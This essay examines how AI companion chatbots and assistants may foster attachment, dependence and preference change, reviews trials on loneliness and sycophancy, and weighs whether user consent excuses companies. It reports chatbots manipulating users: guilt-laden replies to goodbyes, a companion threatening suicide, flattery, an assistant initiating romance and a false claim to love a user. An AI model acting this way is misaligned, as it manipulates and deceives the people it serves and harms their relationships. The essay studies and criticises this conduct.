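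Many of these features are useful. A tutor should remember what a student found hard, and a person in distress at three in the morning may be glad of any reply. De Freitas therefore recommends keeping availability and empathetic responses but removing simulated distress when users leave. This seems a sensible place to start, because users gain very little from being made to feel guilty.

### Design, training and users' own choices

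The same behaviour can have different origins. A flattering reply may come from a company's decision to make its product flattering, from a reward signal that happened to favour flattery, or from a user's request for an adoring companion.

Developers sometimes deliberately design AI systems to keep users engaged. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an effort to do this with chatbots on the Chai platform. The developers used data from users' conversations to train a second model that scored possible replies, and the chatbot rejected those with low scores. In trials on groups of 10,000 new daily users, conversations became up to 70% longer, and over 30% more users stayed. The developers plainly intended people to chat for longer. That doesn't mean they intended anyone to prefer a chatbot to friends, though they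 might have foreseen it.

GPT-4o's flattery was a by-product of training that OpenAI did not want and its guidelines discouraged. But a company that discovers such a by-product and keeps it because it is profitable has made a design decision.

Users also choose what kind of companion they get. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants had a possessive companion that sent messages threatening suicide when she tried to end the relationship. Another user had created the character, basing it on someone with a mental illness in a book the participant hadn't read. Other participants had romantic relationships with general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Chen and Hiniker conclude that the systems "are designed to hold onto users tightly", but chats and interviews mainly show what a system does and can't establish why. The conclusion is better supported for a companion app that sends unprompted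 messages than for a general assistant whose user steered it towards romance.

Knox and colleagues list possible causes of harmful traits, including training data, badly chosen objectives and commercial pressure, and treat each causal link as a hypothesis to test. They also list designing for what users want now instead of what they want to want, which is like handing a cigarette to someone who is trying to quit.

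An investigator would need more than transcripts to find the origin of a behaviour. Company documents might reveal an engagement target. A behaviour that appeared just after a change to the reward signals was probably a by-product, while selection would better explain one that appeared only with users who had asked for it. Kanwal and Tran's model helps by separating the actions a system learns from the setting its designers choose, such as how it presents options and asks for feedback.

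### How selection and influence reinforce each other

In practice, users' choices and a system's influence are hard to separate because each affects the other. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, use the idea of "reinforcing spirals" from media research. People choose what to watch or read partly because of their existing interests. What they find changes those interests a little, which affects what they choose next. So choosing something repeatedly doesn't prove that a person has a fixed preference for it. Noor may spend a hundredth evening with the chatbot because of preferences Noor always had, because the first ninety-nine evenings changed those preferences, or both.

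Suppose Noor tells a chatbot that a friend cancelled dinner, and it replies sympathetically. Noor feels better and next time describes the friend a little more harshly. The chatbot has stored the earlier complaint, so its next reply treats the friend as unreliable. Noor then sees less of the friend and has more free evenings to spend with the chatbot. A reviewer would probably approve each reply on its own, and this can happen even if neither Noor nor the company wanted the friendship to fade.

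Li and colleagues suggest that chatbots could tighten such loops more than social media feeds do. A feed mostly chooses among existing posts, whereas a chatbot can write a new reply to what the user just said. It can infer a lot when people explain their worries and, if it has memory, use this in later sessions. Many people also use the same assistant for work, shopping and their love lives, so what they reveal in one area can affect the advice they get in another. None of this requires further training, since a model that never changes can still contribute to a spiral through its stored notes about a user.

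Spirals don't always keep growing. Suppose Noor moves two evenings to the chatbot, and each evening moved leads Noor to move half an evening more. The two evenings lead to one more, then a half, then a quarter, and the total levels off at four. If each evening moved led to another full evening, the shift would continue until Noor had no evenings left. A new friend or a busy month at work could reduce how much each moved evening adds, and a better memory feature in the chatbot could increase it.

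A similar loop can occur in training. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes how a system's recommendations can contaminate the data that developers later use to train it, which makes users more alike and the system less useful to them. A developer who treats this data as a record of what people independently wanted is partly measuring the effects of the previous version.

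Li and colleagues present the comparison with social media as a guide to what researchers should look for, and say it doesn't prove that repeated use of AI is harmful. If someone becomes more isolated while using a chatbot, the chatbot may be causing the isolation, or they may be using it because they were already becoming isolated. A spiral would involve both, so finding that one is true would not rule out the other.

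## Evidence on dependence, attachment and preference change

People who use chatbots for company are lonelier on average than people who don't, but this is weak evidence of how chatbots affect them. Suppose a town has 100 lonely people and 100 who are not lonely. Sixty of the lonely people and twenty of the others use a companion chatbot, which has no effect on how lonely anyone is. Three-quarters of the users (60 of 80) are then lonely, compared with a third of the non-users (40 of 120). Users are more than twice as likely to be lonely only because lonely people were more likely to seek out the chatbot.

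Following the same people over time helps, but doesn't remove the problem. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because it went with seeing less of other people. But friendships that were already fading could explain both the chatbot use and the lower well-being. Nearly two-thirds of the original group also didn't answer the second survey. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but any such adjustment relies on assumptions about why people dropped out.

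An experiment avoids the first difficulty by assigning people at random. If a coin toss decides who uses the chatbot, each group will contain about the same share of lonely people, so a later difference too large to be luck probably comes from the chatbot. Randomisation supports this conclusion only for whatever the researchers assigned, and it doesn't prevent people from dropping out of the study.

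### Time spent and loneliness

The two kinds of evidence are easy to confuse in the best-known trial. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week study in which researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. They measured time spent with the chatbot, loneliness, socialising, problematic use and emotional dependence, which covered distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it.

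People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent, and socialised less. This is a correlation, because participants chose the extra time themselves. They averaged 5.32 minutes a day, with a range of about 1 to 28. The researchers controlled for how lonely people were at the start, but not for everything else that might make someone talk to a chatbot for longer.

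The randomised comparisons showed smaller differences. At equal daily use, people with either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, but the differences in dependence were only 0.07 and 0.11 on a scale from 1 to 5. People assigned personal topics became slightly lonelier than those who could choose freely, but less dependent. Comparing people at equal use makes even these results less reliable, because the type of chatbot affected how long people used it, and holding time equal therefore partly undoes the randomisation. Participants averaged 6.16 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.35 with text, so someone who types for six minutes may be unusually keen, while someone who uses the expressive voice for six minutes is about average.

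Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the month across the whole study. Because every participant used a chatbot, Fang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot or the holidays caused either change.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to have more than thirty AI assistants blocked for either fourteen days or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile if scores follow a bell curve. The two-week group also met more people in person and felt better supported, but their mood and general well-being did not measurably change.

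Most of these people used ChatGPT for work and practical tasks, and some said that without it they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues instead. So a chatbot might reduce someone's contact with others even if they don't use it for companionship. The effect was larger among people whose accounts were older, but did not depend on how many minutes a day they used it. Time spent per day may therefore not be the main danger.

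Two weeks after the block ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, and the two-week group reported feeling more competent and more autonomous. They also said they were using AI less, but the usage records some of them shared showed no significant difference. About 30% of participants did not answer this last survey. Everyone knew which group they were in and had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week. People too attached to their chatbot to give it up would not have signed up, so the trial provides the least evidence about the most attached users.

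### Evidence of benefit

Chatbots can also relieve loneliness, at least for a while. *CoMPASS* (2026), which presents a test of how chatbots respond to users who become too attached, cites two studies in which talking to a chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports that earlier experiments found AI companions made people less lonely mainly by making them feel heard.

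Both the benefit and the harm are harder to find over several weeks. De Freitas describes a trial in which 183 people chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships with other people. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

These findings are compatible. A conversation can comfort someone that evening, while a month of such conversations replaces some calls to friends. Whether the comfort outweighs the lost contact probably depends on who else is available. Zhao and colleagues' participants turned to people they already knew, but Noor had just moved to a new city and might have spent more evenings alone without the chatbot.

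### Wanting and liking

Psychologists distinguish liking an experience (getting pleasure from it) from wanting it (being driven to seek or continue it). The two usually go together, but one can occur without the other. Someone may keep eating stale crisps while enjoying each one less. In severe addiction, people pursue a drug that gives them little pleasure and does them great harm.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether chatbots can separate wanting from liking. They identified a pattern in a language model's internal activity that made it seek a relationship, and strengthened or weakened the pattern to produce five versions. These ranged from a formal, distant chatbot to one that joked, claimed to have feelings and acted as though it was invested in the user. The researchers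 randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions, and to discussing either personal matters or politics. Participants talked with the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

At the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the difference was only 4 points. Yet signs of attachment grew. Participants' weekly ratings of how sad they felt when conversations ended averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions and rose faster, even as people felt less understood. At the end of the month, users of the warm versions were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. In a separate study of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, warmth made no difference to this inclination a month later.

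The sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, and people may feel some sadness when any month-long routine ends. Still, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. The odds of this were about twice as high as in the single-conversation study, although the researchers had not randomised people between the two studies.

Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because their wanting rose while their liking fell. This figure is less worrying than it sounds, because 25% of people would fall into this group by chance if wanting and liking were unrelated and each were equally likely to rise or fall. The comparison between randomised groups is more informative. About one extra person showed the pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, and one for every 11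 when the conversations were also about personal matters.

This warmth did not improve people's emotional or social health over the month. Its effects were strongest at a moderate level, because the warmest version put people off. By the researchers' measure, the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from their model's default to the level with the greatest effect.

In the ten-session example, the user whose tastes had changed enjoyed the later sessions more, but the participants in this trial enjoyed them less. A company that tracked only ratings might therefore see a reason to make its chatbot less warm, while one that tracked return visits might see a reason to make it warmer. The trial can't confirm this because every session was scheduled, so participants never had to decide whether to come back.

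De Freitas and colleagues did measure a brief choice of this kind. They first had another AI model play a user who chats with a companion app and then says goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye were attempts to keep the user from leaving, for example by making the user feel guilty or hinting at something the user would miss. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. There were no such replies on the sixth app, which a public benefit corporation runs to support mental health.

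They then gave 1,161 adults a fifteen-minute chat that ended with a goodbye and one of several replies. When the chatbot replied with a polite farewell, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. When it said it wanted to tell them one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Curiosity and anger helped explain why people kept chatting, but enjoyment did not. In a sample of the continued conversations, three-quarters of the users repeated that they meant to leave. The result shows that time spent is a poor measure of what people want on reflection. It doesn't show dependence, since people stayed only an extra minute or so and had never used the chatbot before.

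### Preferring a chatbot to friends

Noor's ranking of a chatbot relative to people changed. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring this kind of change. The study followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Some discussed personal problems every other day with a chatbot that flattered them, stayed neutral or challenged them, and the rest had no assigned chatbot. Participants reported how inclined they were to seek advice from the chatbot and from close friends and family.

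People still leaned towards friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the flattering chatbot than with the neutral one. Users of the flattering version spent no less time with other people, but they were slightly less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. This seems to have been mainly because the chatbot made them feel almost as well understood as the people in their lives did.

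The effects are small, but the flattering chatbot produced them in three weeks with no memory of earlier conversations. The shift in where people would go for advice appeared early and then persisted, whereas a reinforcing spiral would have made it grow steadily. The comparison is between two kinds of chatbot, so it shows only the added effect of flattery, not the overall effect of using a chatbot.

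When another 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging chatbot more often praised its objectivity. So many users will choose flattery even if no company pushes it on them.

A single conversation with a chatbot can affect how people treat someone they have wronged. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved. Those with the supportive chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They were also more willing to consult the chatbot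 again. In letters that participants in the paper's experiments wrote to the other person in a dispute, 50% of those who had received a supportive response apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received a disapproving one.

The study had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so part of the difference may come from disapproval making people more contrite. The "dependence" in its title means that people said after one conversation that they intended to use the chatbot again, which is much weaker than finding it hard to give up. But the finding about apologies is relevant to Noor, who owes a sister an apology for a broken promise. Asking the chatbot about the promise might make Noor less likely to apologize.

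### Signs in real conversations

Trials with volunteers may miss rare but serious cases. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such cases in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team used AI models to grade each conversation for attachment, reliance, and three ways it might lead users astray: distorting their beliefs, making moral judgements for them, or taking over decisions that should express their values.

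Severe cases were uncommon. The most frequent of the three, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would still be about 76,000 a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe risks were far more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, appearing in around 8% of them. Some users told the chatbot that they couldn't make decisions, or asked it whether to shower or eat first. About a quarter of conversations with at least moderate reliance involved people who had no functioning support from others.

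The researchers found people who had sent messages written by the AI and immediately regretted it because the words didn't feel like their own. In that week's conversations, they detected no one who had actually adopted a moral judgement at odds with their own values. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because they could see only one conversation at a time and mostly had to rely on users expressing regret. Someone who had come to approve of a new set of values would have nothing to regret, so the method would miss the kind of change that Noor underwent.

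In a separate set of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got more approval than average. Such conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not say whether the increase came from newer models, different users or people growing more willing to confide.

### When a model is withdrawn

GPT-4o, which became notorious for flattery in April 2025, also had devoted users. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 that August and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, many people objected, and some said they had lost a friend or a partner. Within days, OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and people protested again.

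Other evidence suggests that such grief is not limited to one model. *CoMPASS* cites an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, whose members mourned when a new version of a model replaced the old one. De Freitas and colleagues note that users of the companion app Replika reacted similarly after it removed erotic role-play.

These users showed their attachment without prompting from researchers. But we can't infer from public protests how common the attachment was, since people who didn't mind the change had no reason to post. We also can't infer that the model had changed what anyone wanted. Someone who had always longed for a patient listener would be upset to lose one, and some users just thought GPT-4o was better at their work. The users' grief doesn't prove that the relationship was bad for them either, since people also grieve for good friends.

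Zhao and colleagues' participants became less lonely when they lost access to AI. Their response may have differed from these reactions because they had volunteered and knew when they would get it back. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) suggests that the effects of losing a companion may vary with the relationship and the circumstances of the disruption. Advance notice and a chance to say goodbye might therefore matter a good deal. The prospect of grief also makes it harder for attached users to leave, even when cancelling is easy.

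### How much of this is lasting preference change

To show a lasting preference shift, researchers would need to measure what people want before they use a system, randomly assign who uses it, and measure again long after use has stopped or become steady. None of these studies does all three.

| Study | People and duration | What it measured | Bearing on lasting preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults, four weeks | Time spent, loneliness, socialising, dependence | Little |
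| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 adults, four weeks | Liking, attachment, stated wish for AI companionship | A shift by the end of the month |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 adults, three weeks | Stated preference for advice from AI or from close others | A shift during the three weeks |
| Cheng and colleagues | 800 adults, one conversation | Judgements of a conflict, stated intentions | None |
| De Freitas and colleagues | 1,161 adults, one conversation | Choice to keep chatting after a goodbye | None |
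| Sharma and colleagues | 1.5 million conversations in one week | Signs of attachment, reliance and delegated judgement | Could not follow users over time |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 adults, two weeks without AI | Loneliness, social contact, AI use | Reported AI use was still lower two weeks later |

The two trials that measured a preference shift looked at people's desire to use AI for advice or company. Neither tested whether people came to care less about friendship or family in general, which would be a change in values. A small shift after three or four weeks could fade, level off or keep growing over Noor's eight months, and the trials don't show which is most likely.

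Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have begun studying how attachments develop over longer periods. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) reports that they are examining court documents from cases of alleged harm and simulating conversations between chatbots and AI models that play users. They announced the programme in November 2026 without results. Court documents can describe one person's experience in detail over many months, but they come from the worst cases. Researchers can simulate many kinds of user, but would still have to check the results against real people, because simulations can't show whether a real user would neglect their friends.

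### What users could foresee in 2023 and can foresee now

In 2023, people could learn something about the risk of attachment. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who wrote on Reddit in about 2022 that the chatbot had become "real to me" and worried about what would happen to it if they stopped talking. Replika removed erotic role-play in early 2023, which drew attention to how attached its users were. Someone choosing a companion app that year could have found these accounts in a few minutes, but a person who opened ChatGPT for help with a cover letter had much less reason to look for them. None of the experiments in the table above had taken place yet.

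Ordinary users don't read research papers, so what they can reasonably foresee depends mainly on the news, friends and what the product discloses. These sources have improved. In Kirk and colleagues' survey, a third of British participants had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, most of them through general assistants, so many people now know somebody who does this. The protests over GPT-4o were also widely reported.

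| Possible result of regular use | Foreseeable in 2023? | Foreseeable in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Becoming attached to a companion app | Yes, with a little research | Yes |
| Becoming attached to a general assistant | Hardly | Yes, as a risk |
| Wanting a chatbot more while enjoying it less | Only by analogy with other habits | Yes, for someone who follows the research |
| Turning to a chatbot before friends | Only as a guess | Yes, as a risk |
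| Breaking a serious promise to stay with a chatbot | No | Only by inference |
| The effects of a feature the company has not disclosed | No | No |

A risk can be foreseeable without being likely. The average effects in these trials are small, and most people who expect that using a chatbot won't harm their friendships are probably right. A new subscriber today should know that some users become attached, but has no good way to tell whether they will be one of them.

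No trial recorded whether people kept their promises. But chatbot users see slightly less of other people, and flattery makes people less willing to apologise, so there is reason to expect some neglect of friends and family. This evidence makes it foreseeable at sign-up that Noor might let people down in some way, more so than with an ordinary hobby, but not that Noor would break a serious promise. Noor's own experience over the eight months would be a better guide than these studies, if Noor noticed what was changing. The company might notice sooner, because it could see from its records how many evenings Noor spent with the chatbot each month.

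## When "the user chose it" is a defence and when it fails

A company accused of changing what its users want can answer that they chose the product. This answer combines two arguments. The consent defence is that users agreed to use the product, so the company did not wrong them. The autonomy defence is that users are entitled to decide what to become, so interfering would wrong them. Even if the consent defence fails, users' autonomy can still give outsiders a reason not to interfere.

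### The consent defence

Put as generously as possible, the consent defence runs:

1. An act does not wrong someone who has validly consented to it.
2. Adults know that the company they keep changes them, and most have by now heard that some people grow attached to chatbots.
3. Knowing this, they sign up. They decide again each time they open the app, and they can cancel whenever they like.
4. People can consent to a change without knowing beforehand what it will be like.
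5. So users consent to the changes that ordinary use brings about, and the company does not wrong them by changing them.

The claim that consent doesn't require knowing what a change will be like is probably the safest premise, though philosophers who write about transformative experience might attack it. Joona Räsänen has argued that abortion is a transformative experience, and that consent to it may therefore be less stable than many people assume. *Can unpredictability undermine consent?* (BMJ, 2025) points out in reply that the law already accepts consent to organ donation and high-risk surgery, whose effects on a person's life are just as hard to predict.

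The claims about what users know and how freely they renew are weaker. A kidney donor at least knows what the surgeon will do. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues note in *The Code That Binds Us* that digital services usually ask for agreement once, at first use, and that people often accept the terms unread. Even a careful reader couldn't foresee at that point everything they might later use a general assistant for.

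### The autonomy defence

The autonomy defence borrows from an argument about friends and relatives. Akhlaghi (2022), in *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy*, asks when we may try to stop someone else from making a transformative choice. Suppose Adam is wondering whether to become a parent, and his brother Charlie is thinking of talking him out of it. Charlie can't justify this on the grounds that parenthood would be bad for Adam, because he can't know that it would. Even if Charlie has children himself, Adam may experience parenthood very differently. Adam's interests may also change if he becomes a father, and it seems arbitrary to favour either his present interests or his later ones.

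Interference can't always be wrong, since we may stop someone who wants to go on a killing spree to find out what it is like. Akhlaghi's solution is a right to "revelatory autonomy", which is the right to decide for oneself whether to discover, by making a transformative choice, how one's life will go and who one will become. Other people have a matching duty not to interfere, but weightier considerations, such as the lives of the killer's victims, can override it. Because the right rests on the value of self-authorship, interfering with a choice requires stronger reasons the more likely the choice is to affect someone's core preferences, values and identity. For example, stopping someone from going to university requires much better reasons than stopping them from eating their first cheeseburger.

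Akhlaghi counts even rational persuasion as interference, along with force, coercion and manipulation. An argument can be disrespectful if it comes too early or too forcefully, or if the speaker claims to know what the experience would be like for the chooser. But according to the University of Cambridge, Akhlaghi accepts that giving factual information can be justified when the chooser asks for it.

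Applied to AI companions, the defence runs:

1. People have a right to find out who they will become by making transformative choices, and others have a duty not to interfere.
2. The more a choice affects someone's core values, the stronger the reasons for interfering must be.
3. Starting a relationship with an AI companion can be a choice of this kind.
4. Friends, schools and books also change people's values, often without asking, and nobody thinks this is a reason to keep adults away from them.
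5. So the fact that a companion may change its users is not a good enough reason to keep adults away from it.

Justice Everywhere's *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be* gives some support for treating this as real self-discovery. With a companion, people can try out who they want to be without fear of judgement, and may express parts of themselves they usually suppress. It also warns that a companion tends to tolerate cruelty, so users may come to think they treat others better than they do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that supportive relationships can strengthen autonomy by building confidence, but finds the evidence on AI companions mixed. These are risks of exercising the right, and people can have a right to do risky things.

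Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald (2025), in *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, deny that Akhlaghi has discovered a new right. They argue that it would cover many choices that are unlikely to transform anyone, and that it can't hold for many choices that are likely to. They also think Akhlaghi's account requires as much unavailable knowledge as the accounts it is meant to replace. This seems right in at least some cases, because we can't decide that protecting a friend from harm outweighs the friend's right without some idea of how badly the friend's life would go. But Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald agree with Akhlaghi that interference in transformative choices is justified much less often than people suppose, and the autonomy defence needs little more than that.

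The comparison with friends, schools and books shows only that changing people isn't wrong in itself. We still object to a friend who changes someone by lying to them. The comparison also overlooks differences in power. Unlike an AI assistant, a book can't tell which of its readers are lonely. A friend who behaves badly risks the other person's anger and loss of trust, but Manzini and colleagues point out that an AI assistant has no feelings for such sanctions to affect.

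### Objecting to the company without restricting the user

Under the autonomy defence, outsiders should not come between users and the product. It doesn't follow that the company has behaved well. A climber may have the right to attempt a deadly mountain, but that doesn't permit anyone to sell the climber a frayed rope. Similarly, Akhlaghi's right would protect Noor from a sister who secretly deleted the app, but it would not permit the company to manipulate Noor.

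The right may even count against the company. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that ending a long relationship can be highly transformative, especially for someone whose identity revolves around it. If the same is true of leaving some AI companions, a company that uses guilt to keep a user is interfering with that user's transformative choice.

The right Silver proposes, not to undergo transformative experiences, leads to a similar conclusion. Silver imagines a man from the future telling Sarah Connor, in *The Terminator*, that she must have a child because the child will save humanity. Perhaps she should, but demanding it still seems to wrong her. A company that transforms someone who only wanted to practise conversation has a much weaker excuse. Silver is writing about compulsion, but covert change is worse in one respect, because the person never gets a chance to refuse.

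Requiring a company to publish its test results or remove guilt appeals therefore mainly affects its conduct. Limiting an adult's hours or closing the service restricts users, so it needs the strong reasons Akhlaghi asks for. Some measures, such as a ban on sexual content, do both. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants liked an app because it would make sexually explicit images. Another complained that her companion turned every topic to sex and didn't stop when she objected. A ban would protect her but take away a feature he liked, while making sexual content available only on request would suit them both.

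### Hidden effects and users who cannot judge them

Suppose a careful reader of news reports would conclude that one in a hundred lonely users drops most of their friends, while the company knows from its own tests that the figure is one in ten. Noor reads the reports and signs up. Noor has accepted a risk, but a much smaller one than the company knew about.

The company can reply that nobody can disclose everything, that early results are often wrong, and that Noor accepted the general danger. These replies excuse leaving out a doubtful result or a trivial effect, but not hiding a result that would have changed many people's decisions. Hiding such a result is enough to defeat the consent defence, but only for the effect that the company hid, so Noor still has no complaint about late nights that everybody had warned of.

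Akhlaghi's right concerns things that people can learn only by living through them, such as what Noor's new life would feel like. The company already knew the one-in-ten figure and could have told Noor. A defender of autonomy might say that discovery requires not knowing the outcome, but that wouldn't justify withholding the figure.

Children can't competently consent to this kind of influence, even if the company discloses everything. *The Ethics of Artificial Intimacy*, on the Blog of the APA, describes Sewell Seltzer III, who died by suicide at fourteen in 2024 after forming a deep bond with a Character.AI chatbot. He had described its world as more real than his own and withdrawn from his friends and family. His mother sued the company. Whatever caused his death, a fourteen-year-old's agreement to use an app can't authorize a company to foster an attachment this strong.

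We let teenagers choose friends and novels that change them. Silver thinks it would wrong a seventeen-year-old to make him skip his last year of school and start university, even if he would be happier. His claim is against being pushed into a change, so it supports the teenager's complaint against the company. Silver accepts that people who have only just become autonomous may have a weaker claim, because they have not yet shaped their present values themselves. If self-authorship were all that protected children, the youngest would have the least protection. A better reason to protect them is that they need a chance to develop their own judgement before anyone profits from shaping it.

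Adults in crisis are harder to classify. A woman whose husband has just died may be glad to talk to an AI at three in the morning, and it would be insulting to treat all grieving people as incompetent. Her agreement to talk can be valid, but it doesn't permit the company to turn her grief into dependence. Manzini and colleagues say developers should not deliberately create emotional dependence in anyone, and consider this especially important for the recently bereaved. A crisis therefore weakens the consent defence, and defeats it only if the person can't weigh the decision at all.

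### Pressure on a known weakness

One of Chen and Hiniker's participants told his companion he was tired of studying. It replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he immediately asked what was worrying it. Another participant decided to delete her companion after an exam because she no longer needed its support, but their farewell conversation made her doubt the decision.

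As with social robots, knowing that a companion is artificial may not protect users from such appeals. Manzini and colleagues warn that a company can exploit users' attachment to get them to do things they would otherwise refuse, such as sharing more private data.

A company could answer that people often pay to have their feelings influenced, as a cinema audience pays to be frightened. One autistic participant in Chen and Hiniker's study had an AI companion that claimed to have had family trouble like his. He said this helped his mental health and was worth the $40 he paid. Telling him he had not really agreed to it would be high-handed. Many influences partly bypass judgement, and mild, familiar ones barely weaken the consent defence.

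The defence fails completely when a company knowingly exploits a user's weakness to work against what the user has said they want. A user who says she is leaving has not agreed to let the product use her sympathy to change her mind. Chen and Hiniker's interviews can't show what the companies knew. If a company didn't know, it is less to blame, but the user still hasn't consented to the pressure.

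### Change without a decision

Many of the most devoted users of companion apps seem to have drifted into their attachment, as Noor did. According to the Blog of the APA, many say they started experimenting for fun and gradually became captivated.

This is a problem for the autonomy defence, because Akhlaghi's right covers only voluntary transformative choices. Akhlaghi sets aside changes that are the unintended result of something a person did, and Noor's change fits that description better. Noor never set out to discover what it is like to prefer a chatbot to friends. The right may still protect Noor's decision about whether to continue, once Noor sees that there is a decision to make.

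But drifting into something only weakens the defence, because people also drift into many of the best things in their lives. If drifting cancelled consent, hardly anyone would have consented to their closest friendships. The defence is weaker still if the company can see the change in its records and the user has not noticed, or if the product sets the pace. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants was using a general assistant when it ended an essay by thanking its "human partner". She asked what it meant, it asked whether she would be willing, and she said yes. The assistant started the romance, but she at least had a moment to decide, which Noor never had.

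A company might instead rely on the user's approval after the change. Ullmann-Margalit's *Big Decisions* (2006) mentions a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become as boring as his friends who had them. He had a child, became just as boring, and was happy. His happiness matters, but approving of a change afterwards is not the same as consenting to it. If the product also caused the approval, the approval isn't even good evidence that the change suited the user.

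This weakens the consent defence because the company can no longer rely on the user's later approval. That matters little if the user validly agreed to the change beforehand, but without such an agreement the company has no consent to rely on. The approval is worth even less if it rests on a falsehood. One participant asked her companion whether it would find her if it came into the real world. It said it would, and she concluded that it probably loved her.

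### Costly exits and changing products

The claim that users consent again whenever they open the app holds only if they could easily stop. Suppose that life with the chatbot now gives Noor 5 units of wellbeing a month and life without it would give 8, but leaving would cause a one-off loss of 20 units through grief and the effort of rebuilding friendships. The gain of 3 units a month wouldn't make up for this loss until the seventh month. If Noor looks only six months ahead, Noor will stay, although every month after the initial loss would be better. Noor's continued use therefore doesn't show that Noor is content, because the difficulty of leaving is enough to explain it.

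The harm can be practical too. Manzini and colleagues imagine a visually impaired person who doesn't register for help with getting around a city because an AI assistant already provides it. If the company withdraws the assistant, this person loses that help and isn't registered for the alternative.

But it is usually hard to leave anything valuable, including a good piano teacher. The difficulty counts against the company mainly if the company added it to keep people from leaving. It can be hard to tell this kind of difficulty from the kind that comes from the app's value. The man who paid $40 also wanted to leave one app, Kindroid, but went back because its characters' moving faces were so lifelike. The faces were part of what he enjoyed, and they also made it hard to leave. Difficulty in leaving therefore weakens the consent defence, and defeats it for the later months if the company deliberately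 created that difficulty.

Products also change after people have agreed to use them. If an update gives an AI companion a memory and has it plead with users who try to leave, those who signed up for the earlier version have not consented to the new influence. Companies must be free to update software, and users don't want to read a consent form for every repair, so a minor change can reasonably fall under the original agreement. But if a change gives the product a new kind of influence, "the user chose it" is no defence for that influence until the user agrees to it.

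Removing a feature raises a different problem. When the company behind Replika removed some features in 2023, one user felt their AI partner had "got a lobotomy". The main complaint can't be that the company influenced users without permission, because it had stopped doing something. Manzini and colleagues treat such cases as failures of care, and argue that developers who let people become dependent on a product should take steps to limit the harm of withdrawing it.

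### Harm to people who never agreed

Noor's consent can't waive the claims of Noor's sister. Manzini and colleagues accept that a relationship with an assistant may be inappropriate even if it benefits the user, for example if the user neglects loved ones who materially depend on them. Akhlaghi's right has the same limit, since harm to others can outweigh it.

A company could object that the harm to the sister came through Noor's own decision. We don't blame a novelist when a reader misses a family dinner to finish the book. This reply is good for a product that is merely enjoyable, but weaker for one built to compete with the user's other commitments. It depends on who caused the harm, not on whether Noor agreed. Noor's agreement may still answer Noor's own complaint, but it doesn't help the company against the sister's.

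| Condition | Effect on the consent defence | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| The company hid an important effect | Defeats it alone | Only for that effect |
| The user was a child | Defeats it alone | A parent may agree to a limited use, such as tutoring |
| The user was in crisis | Weakens it | Defeats it if the user could not weigh the decision |
| The company exploited a known weakness | Defeats it alone | Mild bypassing only weakens it |
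| The user drifted into the change | Weakens it | Regular chances to take stock can help |
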